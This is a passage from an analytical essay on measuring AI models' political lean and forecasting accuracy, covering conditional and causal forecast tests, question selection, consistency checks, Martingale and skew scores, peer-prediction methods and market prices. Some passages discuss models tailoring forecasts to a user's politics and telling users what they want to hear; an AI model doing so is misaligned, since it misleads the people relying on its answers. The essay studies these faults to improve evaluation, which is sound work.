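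Only one of the 1,024 combinations can occur, so a tester can never score the rest. Someone also has to choose the variables. Leaving out a common cause leaves the false effect in place, while including something the election changes, such as business confidence a month later, can hide a real effect. Democrats and Republicans who disagree about the economy are likely to disagree about which variables to include too.

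FutureSearch's simpler approach is to tell its forecaster to imagine advising the person about to make the decision, and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical. The company recommends this only when one identifiable person is deciding, that person supplies the background, the decision is close, and it is hard to reverse. A grant to a charity meets these conditions. An election or an act of Congress does not, because no one person decides it, and FutureSearch admits that it did not fix its own example about the pause. Its evidence that the method works is that the model's reasoning resembles a good adviser's, which is much weaker evidence than a record of scored forecasts.

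### Causal forecasts in a game

Alexander reports, without giving figures, that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before his November 2026 article. The models seemed not to understand the concept fully. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought models were still worse than the best superforecasters at conditional questions, and would not guess whether models were better than an average smart person.

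He also describes the institute's plan to test causal forecasts in *Freeciv*, a free strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. A researcher can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on, as often as necessary, which is impossible with real events.

Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) had tried this on a small scale in June, in *ForecastBench-Sim*. They copied saved games, switched one civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 extra gold, and asked models what would happen next. They describe these pilots as demonstrations, not a fully powered test.

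*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with a larger version. The researchers had computer players play eight Freeciv games to turn 60, then replayed each game 1,000 times from that point. If a city fell in 300 of the replays, its true chance of falling was about 30%, so the researchers could compare a forecast with a probability instead of a single outcome. They asked 24 models for forecasts, told them one true fact about a later stage of the game, and asked again.

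On the 185 questions where the fact should have shifted the forecast by more than five percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged how far to move, and on average their second forecasts were no more accurate than their first. No model beat a simple rule that used only the event's frequency in other games.

This is weaker evidence that the models struggle with conditional questions than it seems. They also lost to the same kind of rule on ordinary Freeciv questions about events of moderate probability, so some of the failure must come from not knowing the game. The researchers also used the lowest reasoning setting each model allowed. Finally, the questions were conditional rather than causal. For example, a civilisation that builds a wonder may later win a war because it was rich enough to do both.

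For causal questions, the November study used a simulated epidemic. Models received a report on the first 20 days of an outbreak among 5,000 people, then forecast new infections with and without a vaccination campaign on day 21. All 23 models with complete answers beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. That forecast was easy to beat because the prompt gave both the share of people vaccinated and the vaccine's effect, a 95% cut in the chance of infection per exposure. In the scenario without vaccination, only seven of 24 models beat a forecast from textbook equations.

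Alexander argues that the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting may be similar in games and in reality, so Freeciv can provide at least preliminary data. That seems reasonable for testing whether a model understands the difference between the three, but it can't show whether a model is right about tariffs. In a simulation, a programmer would have to decide how strongly tariffs affect prices, and would therefore be settling the disputed question.

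### Results that nobody has published yet

New information can still emerge about causes and past events, and a model can forecast it. In January 2027, for example, all the crimes of 2026 have happened, but the FBI has yet to publish its annual count. People who disagree about whether crime rose in 2026 can therefore forecast that count. City police forces publish some figures earlier, so the tester should question the model before those appear or record which of them it could see. The method also works for older periods when a researcher is about to analyse records that nobody has examined, but not for figures that have been public for years.

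A causal claim can be forecast when someone runs a trial to test it. Suppose researchers plan to choose 50 of 100 neighbourhoods by lottery, double the police patrols there, and compare crime after a year. The lottery prevents factors that also affect crime, such as poverty and last year's crime rate, from affecting which neighbourhoods get the patrols. In the election example, if a coin toss had picked the winner, the economy would have shrunk 17.5% of the time under either party.

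Researchers often register a trial publicly before it starts, stating what they will measure and how. The tester can give the model that plan and ask what effect the trial will report. When people dispute an existing study, the tester can instead ask about a replication, which repeats the study with new participants. In the lean formula, the reported effect then replaces the 0 or 1 outcome, so the error is the forecast effect minus the reported one.

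*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) used this approach on 1,459 questions from 36 papers that first appeared in 2026. Without web access, the models read each study's registration or analysis plan and predicted the size of the effect. Vivalt converted the effects to standard deviations, a measure of how much an outcome varies between people, to make studies of different outcomes comparable.

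The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 of the questions, from 21 papers released since May. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations. On an IQ test, where the standard deviation is 15 points, that would be less than one point. Most of the effects were small too, so a comparison with simpler forecasts is more informative:

| Forecast (papers since May 2026) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
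| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| No effect | 0.040 |

Astra's error was about 39% lower than the error from always predicting the average effect. The models also gave ranges meant to contain 80% of the results. The ranges contained 75% to 83% of the results for five of the six models, but only 65% for GPT-5.1, the oldest.

This was a backtest whose window for Astra opened just after the model's reported training cutoff, well before the model's release. Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures of each study's findings, excluded papers that had any, and asked the models to report results they remembered. Even with up to half of the papers removed, starting with those it had predicted best, each model still beat the average-effect forecast. Leakage is therefore unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

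The selection of results is harder to deal with. AI models drafted 14,103 questions from the registrations, and only about a tenth reached the final analysis. Most of the others had no matching number in the finished paper. If researchers tend to omit disappointing results, this kind of test will miss those results. Vivalt also warns that well-documented studies may be the easiest to predict.

Earlier work covered subjects closer to politics. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, and 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in its training data. These correlations are high, but they don't measure political bias, because they would not change if the model overstated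 every effect in the left's favour by the same amount.

*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports that a model predicted the results of 276 experiments from well-known economics papers with 78% accuracy. The model may have read about these experiments in training, but it still had difficulty with those involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which would be common in a political test.

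Success in one field may not carry over to another. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) ran new experiments for *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, which avoided the problem of published answers. They tested 288 ideas for improving or worsening AI programs on eight tasks and asked five models to predict the new scores. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the ideas, and the actual results explained 49% of the variation in its predictions. The share of variation explained ranged by task from 94% for detecting toxic comments to 39% for identifying dog breeds. To find out whether a model is accurate about policing, a tester should therefore use trials of policing.

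Such trials settle narrow questions. Doubling patrols in 50 neighbourhoods does not show what would happen if a whole country cut its police budgets, and governments do not assign tariffs at random. Two of the studies that Vivalt collected, on school phone bans and on stopping people from buying sugary drinks with food assistance, examined actual policies without randomising them. They compared changes in places that adopted the policy with changes elsewhere. This method works only if both groups would have changed in similar ways without the policy, and people who dislike the result can reject that assumption.

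The researcher who reports a trial also has some of an arbiter's power. Registering the trial limits that power because the researcher must report the measure chosen beforehand or explain publicly why they didn't.

### Reasons to keep a question out

Once a tester has hundreds of usable questions, someone has to choose which ones to ask. The contestant asked the critic why it would matter if politics influenced that choice. The critic replied with three cases, using invented words to avoid an argument about real issues. Casinos can replace the invented words here.

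1. A campaigner opposes casinos because they cause gambling addiction. Most of her allies also think that casinos increase crime, which she privately doubts. A model that repeats the claim about crime helps her cause, so she resists questions that would test it, while accepting questions about addiction.
2. Casinos are so unpopular that a model is already as hostile to them as it could be. A question about their effects can only make the model less hostile, perhaps just by chance. Asking it publicly would also suggest that the harm is in doubt. People who share the general view therefore oppose every question about casinos.
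3. A lobbyist says that he opposes casinos because they cause crime. In fact, a rival business pays him, and he doubts his own claim. He has persuaded many people, and through them the model, so he opposes any question about crime.

These people don't have to give their real reason for objecting to a question. They can say it is badly worded or trivial, which is sometimes true.

The contestant again argued that biases on different issues are correlated. Biases about the war in Ukraine, for example, correlate with biases about US domestic politics, so removing every question about Ukraine would not hide a model's bias about the war. The critic responded that this correlation would intensify the fight over the list of questions. Anyone who wanted to protect a bias about Ukraine would now have a reason to attack all the related questions and to ally with groups that care about the domestic ones.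 Their opponents would do the same, which would draw in every faction.

The critic has the stronger argument. Even if models' leans on two issues had a fairly strong correlation of 0.6, the lean on one would account for only 36% of the variation in the other. The contestant's evidence also comes from people, who often adopt their party's whole set of opinions. A model may lean to one side on one subject merely because most of its training text on that subject came from that side.

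Better selection would not solve the problem in the second case. If Democrats and Republicans both expect casinos to increase crime, the question isn't politically charged, and a test that weights questions by political charge will ignore it. The model could be badly wrong about casinos without leaning towards either party. To find such errors, a tester has to include some questions the parties agree on and score them for accuracy.

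### How a fair-looking choice changes the ranking

Nobody has to cheat for selection to matter. Suppose that two models both lean left, but on different subjects:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Lean on economic questions | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Lean on crime questions | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Lean on a set with 80 economic and 20 crime questions | 0.066 | 0.030 |
| Lean on a set with 20 economic and 80 crime questions | 0.024 | 0.060 |

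In both sets, "yes" favours each party equally often, every question resolves cleanly, and neither party would have an obvious reason to complain. Yet A looks more than twice as biased as B on the first set and less biased than B on the second. A has the larger lean whenever economic questions make up more than half of the set, and no fact about the models determines whether they should.

Opposite leans can also cancel out in an average. A model that leans left by 0.08 on economic questions and right by 0.08 on crime questions would have an average lean of zero on a set with equal numbers of each.

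Real tests of accuracy show similar effects. In the November Freeciv study, the nine models that beat the simple frequency rule on rare events were those that gave the lowest probabilities to everything, which made them less accurate on events with a middling chance. A test of unlikely political upheavals would favour such models, while one of close votes would count against them.

Which model scores best also depends on the form of the question. Among the nine models that the June study compared most closely, GPT-5.1 had the best score on yes-or-no questions and o3 had the best score on quantities. More capable models generally did better in the November study. But Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models made worse forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster but may suddenly change course, as epidemics and financial bubbles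 do. Someone could therefore make newer models look like worse forecasters by choosing the subject carefully, without misreporting any results.

### Random draws, quotas and weights

One remedy is to fix a long list in advance and draw questions from it at random. The list could contain every figure that federal statistical agencies are due to publish next year, or every registered trial whose results are due. The campaigner against casinos could then remove the question about crime only by removing a whole category of data, which other people would notice.

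A mechanical list contains many irrelevant questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticizes existing AI benchmarks for including questions about chess players' ratings and podcast rankings, which have no bearing on policy. If only 10% of a list is politically contested, a tester who needs 750 contested questions has to draw about 7,500. It takes less work to have a panel from both parties forecast a sample first, then keep the questions that divide the parties by more than a threshold set beforehand. The list is also limited to what governments and researchers decide to measure, so it omits harms on which no one collects data.

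A second remedy is to let each side nominate the same number of questions, with no power to veto the other's. If the critic's campaigner or lobbyist wants to suppress a question, their opponents can nominate it. An alliance of factions gets no more nominations than a single group. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) is a partial precedent. It drew on interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions whose answers would change people's minds about the risks of AI. People who nominate such questions reveal what they would accept as evidence against their own view.

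In a political contest, however, each side would have a reason to nominate questions that embarrass the model in the other side's favour. Suppose that a model's errors cancel out over all possible questions. The left finds 50 on which the model errs towards the right by an average of 0.20, while the right, with less skill or less money, finds 50 on which it errs towards the left by 0.10. The measured lean is

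½ × (−0.20) + ½ × 0.10 = −0.05

so a neutral model appears to lean right. Collecting nominations before a model is released would make this harder, although groups could still practise on its predecessor. Equal quotas also do nothing for questions that both parties prefer to avoid.

The third remedy is to publish the results for each subject and let readers apply their own weights. Someone who cares equally about crime and the economy would find that models A and B both lean left by 0.045, and could see that a small change in the weights would put either one ahead. But the publisher of a leaderboard usually wants a single number, and once the results are known, each company can find weights that favor its own model. The tester should therefore announce the headline weights before collecting any forecasts, perhaps based on a survey of which issues voters consider most important, though no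 weighting can make up for questions left out of the test.

Random draws give the strongest protection against people who want to influence the result, so the main score should come from randomly drawn questions, with separate figures for each subject. The tester can then add equal numbers of questions nominated by each side and report those results separately. If a model looks neutral on the random questions but shows a strong bias on the questions one side nominated, either that side picked the model's worst errors or the list used for the random draw missed a subject on which the model is biased. Testing the model on new, randomly drawn questions about the same subject would help show which explanation is correct.

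## Scores that need no outcome

If testers could score forecasts without outcomes, arguments over who picks the questions and who records the answers would matter less, and testers would not have to wait years for long-term questions to resolve. Some researchers try to do this by checking whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. Others compare the model's forecasts with those of other forecasters.

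### Betting against a model's probabilities

Suppose a model gives the Democrats a 60% chance of winning the next presidential election and, when asked separately, gives the Republicans 60%. Only one party can win, so at least one forecast is too high. A trader could exploit this by selling two tickets at the model's implied price of 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if the Democrats win and one that pays $1 if the Republicans do. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

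Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use this kind of guaranteed profit to measure inconsistency. At fixed prices the trader could repeat the trade forever, so they assume that trading moves the price. A trader who moves the probability of an event from p to q earns ln(q/p) if it happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. In the example, the trader's best move is to bring both forecasts down to 50%. If the Democrats win, the profit is

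ln(0.5/0.6) + ln(0.5/0.4) = −0.182 + 0.223 = 0.041

and it is the same if the Republicans win. For any two opposite events with forecasts a and b, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

which is zero when a + b = 1. The researchers count a pair as inconsistent if the profit is at least 0.01, which is roughly the profit from forecasts of 50% and 60%.

One study applied ten kinds of consistency check to forecasts. In one, the chance that the Democrats win the House, multiplied by the chance that Congress repeals a tariff if they do, must equal the chance that both happen. In another, the chances that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the better reasoning models, failed more than half of those tests.

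To find out whether consistency predicts accuracy, the researchers tested about a dozen forecasters built on models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. They used questions that had already resolved, so they could compare the size of each forecaster's violations with its Brier score. These are the correlations:

| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
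|---|---|---|
| Conditional check (the tariff example) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Opposite events | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on a college-level exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The combined score predicted accuracy only slightly better than the exam, whose answers aren't probabilities. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. A second measure of violations, based on a statistical test, predicted accuracy better, with combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. All these figures are rough because there were so few forecasters.

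Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found a similar pattern in 15 newer models. They asked each model for the probabilities of 14 related events about a stock's return on the next trading day. As a measure of inconsistency, they calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting at those probabilities. The models' rankings by consistency and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91, but the guaranteed profits varied by a factor of about 100, while the Brier scores were all between 0.197 and 0.216. Some of the models may have seen the test period in training, which could have improved both scores.

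In further experiments with one of the models, gpt-oss-120b, irrelevant remarks by the user, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", made the forecasts less consistent. Asking about all 14 events in a single prompt removed almost all the inconsistency. Differences in how testers pose the questions may explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models already handle mutually exclusive and nested events reliably.

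A tester should therefore ask each question in a separate conversation, as different users would. The tester could also use separate conversations to check whether a model adjusts its forecasts to the user's politics. If the model gives high inflation a greater probability when the user mentions voting Republican, it has given two probabilities for the same event, and the tester can see the fault without knowing the inflation figure.

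Making forecasts consistent does not reliably make them more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to reduce a trader's profit, the forecasts improved on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, compared several ways of reconciling forecasts that GPT-5.1 had made with web search on ForecastBench questions:

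| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| A language model with no special training | +4.0% | −100% |
| The nearest set of consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| A language model trained partly on past outcomes | −9.3% | −83% to −86% |

The first method removed every violation but made the forecasts worse. The most accurate method, which had learned from outcomes, left some violations. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites evidence that training a model on outcomes also makes it more consistent, even when consistency isn't a goal of the training.

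The checks are also easy to pass without any knowledge. A model that answers 50% to everything passes the test on opposite events, although it fails the conditional check because 50% of 50% is 25%, not the 50% it answered. A more serious gap for a political test is that the checks can miss partisan bias. In an even race, a model that gives the Democrats 70% and the Republicans 30% is consistent, and so is one that gives the reverse.

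### Predictable changes of mind

A rational forecaster who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today. Their beliefs should form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to look for entrenchment, a tendency to reason towards the view one started with.

They record a model's belief at the start and end of its reasoning and fit a straight line:

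Change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × starting belief + error

The Martingale Score is the estimated slope, β₁:

M = Σ(dᵢ − d̄)(bᵢ − b̄) ÷ Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²

Here bᵢ is the starting belief on question i, dᵢ is the change during reasoning, and bars mark averages. A rational reasoner should score about zero. If M is 0.1, the average change is six percentage points higher for beliefs that start at 80% than for beliefs that start at 20%. For example, beliefs might move from 80% to 83% and from 20% to 17%.

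The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, in three domains. Another AI model read the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed at each stage. These are the average scores when the models reasoned step by step:

- 0.037 on forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket
- 0.103 on disputes from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own opinions
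- 0.086 on decisions about whether a conference should accept a scientific paper

Of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and domain, 51 had positive scores. Oddly, all three exceptions came from paper reviews in which the prompt told the model to stick to its initial view. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, the scores were scattered around zero.

On forecasting questions, Martingale Scores further from zero went with worse Brier scores. Models with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than always answering 50%, while those near 0.04 did worse. He and colleagues could not show the same link for paper reviews, perhaps because acceptance decisions are unreliable. The disputes on Change My View have no outcomes, so nobody can check whether a high score there means worse judgement. Political arguments are often more like those disputes than like forecasting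 questions.

The most stubborn model possible would get a perfect score. If it never changes its mind, every dᵢ is zero and so is M.

A model that reasons well can also get a bad score. Suppose a model starts at 70% on half of its questions and 30% on the other half, and reasoning moves these forecasts to 75% and 25%. Its Martingale Score is 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 0.25, which looks like entrenchment. But if 75% of the events in the first group happen and 25% of those in the second do, the final forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The starting forecasts were too cautious, and reasoning corrected them. Without the outcomes, a tester can't distinguish this model from one whose reasoning made it overconfident.

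### Asking for success and failure separately

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, look for a different fault, a preference for good news. They wrote 60 short scenarios about exams, businesses, public policies and other subjects. Each model estimated the chance of success and, in a separate question, the chance of failure. The researchers then calculated

Skew = chance of success + chance of failure − 100

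with both chances in per cent. They call a model optimistic if its average skew is positive and pessimistic if it is negative. By this measure, 14 of 16 models were optimistic, with scores from +4.2 to +16.6. The two pessimists were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7). When a scenario stated the odds, every model repeated them correctly and the skew was zero.

"Optimistic" is a misleading name for a positive skew, because swapping the chances of success and failure doesn't change the skew. The paper opens with a model that assigned a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Its skew is −15, which would count as pessimistic even though the model assigned success a much higher chance than failure.

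The average answers of six models show how much this matters. The last column gives one estimate per model, which is the average of its stated chance of success and 100 minus its stated chance of failure.

| Model | Success | Failure | Skew | Combined chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 47% |
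| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47% |

Haiku counts as an optimist and Sonnet as a pessimist, but their combined estimates are almost the same. Cho and Koshiyama describe GPT-5.4-mini's result as inflation of both answers rather than optimism. Their main finding is better described as showing that most models tend to give opposite outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Whether any model is too hopeful remains unknown, because the scenarios are invented and have no outcomes.

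The tendency depends heavily on the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. That training lowered the skew by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen models tested and raised it by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama models. Testers should therefore repeat the measurement for each new version of a model.

In a test of political lean, a balanced set of questions cancels out a model's tendency to give every question too high a probability, but not its optimism. Suppose a Republican is president, so his supporters expect low inflation and his opponents expect high inflation. A model that overestimates the probability of good news by five percentage points will give too high a probability to "Will inflation stay below 3%?" and too low a one to "Will inflation be 3% or more?" Both errors favour the right, so the model's lean is −0.05 however the tester words the questions. Under a Democratic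 president, the same model's lean would be +0.05.

States with Democratic governors and states with Republican ones publish unemployment and crime figures at the same time, so a tester can use forecasts of those figures to separate optimism from partisanship without waiting for a new president. An optimistic model would overrate the chance of good results in both groups, while a partisan model would overrate it only in states governed by the party it favours.

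Skew alone could not reveal a partisan model that gives every Democratic policy a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure, and every Republican policy the reverse, because its skew is zero.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

Since a model's own answers can't show whether it is right, a tester might compare them with other people's. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a method called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than the group predicted:

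Score = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

A second part of the score rewards people for predicting the shares accurately.

Suppose 60% of a panel say that a tariff will raise prices by more than 3%, and the panel had predicted that 50% would say so. Those who said "yes" score ln(0.6/0.5) = +0.18, and those who said "no" score ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.22. The method encourages honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes "yes" therefore expects "yes" to be more common than the rest of the panel does. Under Prelec's assumptions, including that everyone else answers honestly, an honest answer has the highest expected score.

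Despite its name, the serum rewards honesty rather than truth, and its formula does not depend on what prices do. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses it to train a model not to tell users what they want to hear. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) evaluates language models with a related method, peer prediction. Peer prediction scores a model's answer by how much it helps another model predict what others will say, and the researchers report that the method resists deception.

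These methods work badly when most of the group makes the same mistake. Suppose nine of ten models have learned a false claim from similar training text, and the group predicts that 80% will repeat it. Each of the nine scores ln(0.9/0.8) = +0.12, while the one that answers correctly scores ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.69.

In reciprocal scoring, each forecaster predicts the other forecasters' probabilities rather than their opinions, and the score depends on how close the prediction is. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this could produce good forecasts. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for all of them to choose.

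*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested reciprocal scoring by randomly assigning people to different scoring methods. Forecasters under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes with a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. This is good evidence that the method can motivate people to think carefully. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends it as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores for subjects such as distant catastrophes, where outcomes come too late.

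Comparing forecasters with one another could also save time on ordinary questions. According to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, reliably distinguishing skill from luck takes about 100 questions, but such comparisons may identify good forecasters before the questions resolve.

Reciprocal scoring is riskier on contested questions, because forecasters may expect one another to be biased. Suppose the true chance of an event is 40%, but everyone expects the others to say 60%. If the penalty is the squared difference from the others' forecast, a forecaster who says 60% loses nothing and one who says 40% loses 0.04. Even someone who knows the true chance therefore scores best by saying 60%. Language models trained on similar text might be especially good at predicting one another's biases.

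Someone also has to choose the crowd, and that choice affects the result. If Democrats give a claim 70% and Republicans give it 30%, a panel with equal numbers averages 50%, while a panel of 70 Democrats and 30 Republicans averages 58%. A model that assigns the claim 58% would look biased compared with the first panel and neutral compared with the second. This makes the panel an arbiter whose authority rests only on who joined it, whereas an expert panel at least claims to know the subject.

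### Market prices instead of outcomes

Prediction markets seem to offer a better crowd, since traders lose money when they are wrong. In their study of the war in Ukraine, Khandoga and colleagues used later prices in place of outcomes.

A market price is also less affected by chance than an outcome. If the price m is the true probability of an event, scoring a forecast p by its squared distance from the price, (p − m)², removes the part of the Brier score that depends on chance, so the tester needs fewer questions.

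Replacing the outcome with the market price in the lean formula gives the mean of c(p − m), which is the model's lean minus the market's lean. This difference shows how far the model is from the traders but not which of them is closer to the truth, so using it as a score makes the market price the standard.

Their prices have a known fault on political questions. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices with outcomes in 353 million trades on 429,000 contracts from Kalshi and Polymarket, covering trades up to the end of 2025. Le fitted the equation

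ln(P/(1 − P)) = a + b × ln(m/(1 − m))

where P is the actual probability of the event. If a is close to zero, a value of b above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%. For political contracts on Kalshi between two days and a week before they closed, b was 1.83. Setting a to zero, a price of 70 cents then corresponds to a probability of about 83%.

Le found the same pattern without this equation by comparing prices directly with frequencies. The expected calibration error on Kalshi was 11.7 percentage points for politics and at most 2.2 for any other subject. Political prices on Polymarket were also too close to 50%. Because trades in the same event are closely related, the evidence is less precise than 353 million independent trades would provide.

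Le suggests that people with strong, opposing convictions may keep political prices away from the extremes, but the data cannot establish the cause. On Kalshi, large political trades took place at prices even closer to 50% than small ones did, which is some evidence against the assumption that the best-informed traders make the biggest bets.

Suppose a tester scores models against market prices from a week before an election in which the Democrats are ahead. On each of 50 questions, the market gives 70% to the outcome that favours the left, and the true probability is 83%. An accurate model gives 83% and appears to lean left by 0.13, while a model that copies the price appears neutral. If the favourites were evenly divided between the parties, these errors would cancel out in the measured lean, but the accurate model would still seem less accurate than the copier.

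A tester could first use Le's estimates to correct the prices. But Le could estimate the correction only by comparing past prices with outcomes. The correction may also change as different people join the markets, so the tester would need new outcomes to keep it up to date.

### A consistent forecaster that is always wrong

Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. The same can be true of political forecasts. Suppose a model gives 100% to every outcome the left expects and 0% to every outcome the right expects. Its forecasts are coherent, further reasoning doesn't change them, and every other model in the comparison shares them. Every forecast would still be wrong if all the questions turned out as the right expected.

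| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Profit a trader can guarantee | 0 (perfect) |
| Martingale Score | 0 (perfect) |
| Skew | 0 (perfect) |
| Distance from the other models' forecasts | 0 (perfect) |
| Brier score | 1 (the worst possible) |
| Lean | +1 (the furthest left possible) |

Real errors are smaller and harder to notice. A model might always give 65% to the outcome that favours the left and 35% to its opposite. It would get the same results on the first three measures whether 65% or 60% of the left-favouring outcomes happened. A tester would need the outcomes of about 750 independent questions to distinguish the two cases reliably.

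## From an accurate forecast to a truthful answer

A voter who asks a chatbot whether tariffs raise prices rarely wants a probability for next December's consumer price index. The model's forecasting record matters to that voter only as evidence about its ordinary answers. The argument for relying on it has four steps:

1. The model forecasts contested events accurately and without a lean.
2. Its forecasts reflect what it believes about the disputed subject.
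3. In conversation, it tells people what it believes.
4. Its judgement is as good on questions that nobody can score as on those that testers have scored.

If all four hold, people can trust the model's descriptions of contested matters. Forecasting tests check only accuracy and lean, so a model with an excellent record could still fail at any later step.

### Does the number reflect a belief?

A model can forecast well from base rates without any understanding of causes. Of the 65 betting markets on Russian territorial gains described earlier, 62 resolved "no". A model that answered 5% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.044 without using any information about either army. Similarly, a model can forecast inflation passably from how often it has exceeded 3% and still give wrong answers about what tariffs do.

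The stated number may also have little connection with the model's other answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports an experiment in which models rated their confidence in each of four answers to a question. Only one answer could be right, so the ratings should have added up to 100%. The average totals exceeded that and depended partly on who had supposedly proposed the answers. They ranged from roughly 198% to 315% when the prompt presented the answers as the model's own, and from 135% to 243% when it presented them as the user's.

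Strong models do better on tests that compare their stated probabilities with their decisions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models information about a patient and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they asked what to do about the same patient. If the stated probability included everything the model had inferred about the disease, also knowing the decision should not help predict who is ill. It did help, so the probabilities left something out, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

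*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) asked language models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, a game in which players try to identify a secret werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for probabilities and others for decisions, including bets at stated odds. The study used a model's answers to one kind of question to predict its answers to the other. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable.

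When a leading model gives a probability of 70%, the number therefore probably reflects something that also guides its other answers. Neither study focused on politically contested questions, though. Consistency also doesn't show that a model understands causes, because a model that relies on base rates can bet consistently too.

### Does the conversation reflect the belief?

Suppose a model forecasts a 30% chance that inflation will exceed 3% under a new tariff. When a voter asks about the tariff, the model writes, "The tariff will not push inflation above 3%," and readers take this to mean a chance of about 5%. If 30% is correct, the model's forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better), but the 5% that readers infer has an expected score of 0.27. A forecasting leaderboard would show only the score for the model's forecast.

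In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) compared the two ways of expressing confidence on general-knowledge questions. They collected people's interpretations of phrases such as "I'm fairly sure" and trained a small program to estimate how confident a sentence would sound to a reader. These are their results for GPT-5-mini on three sets of questions. Discrimination is the chance that a correct answer carries more confidence than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

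| Question set | Calibration error, prose | Calibration error, stated number | Discrimination, prose | Discrimination, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| NQ-Open | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| PopQA | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.79 |

The prose was better calibrated than the numbers on two of the three sets, but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on all three. Telling the model to hedge when it was unsure improved the prose on both measures every time, so the model could evidently convey more about its uncertainty than it normally did.

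The number a model states may not be its best estimate either. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Probabilities taken from the models' internal calculations were the best calibrated, followed by agreement between repeated answers, then hedged prose, and finally stated numbers.

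Readers can also misjudge how accurate an answer is. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites research in which users overestimated the accuracy of models' answers, and longer explanations made them more confident whether or not the answers were right.

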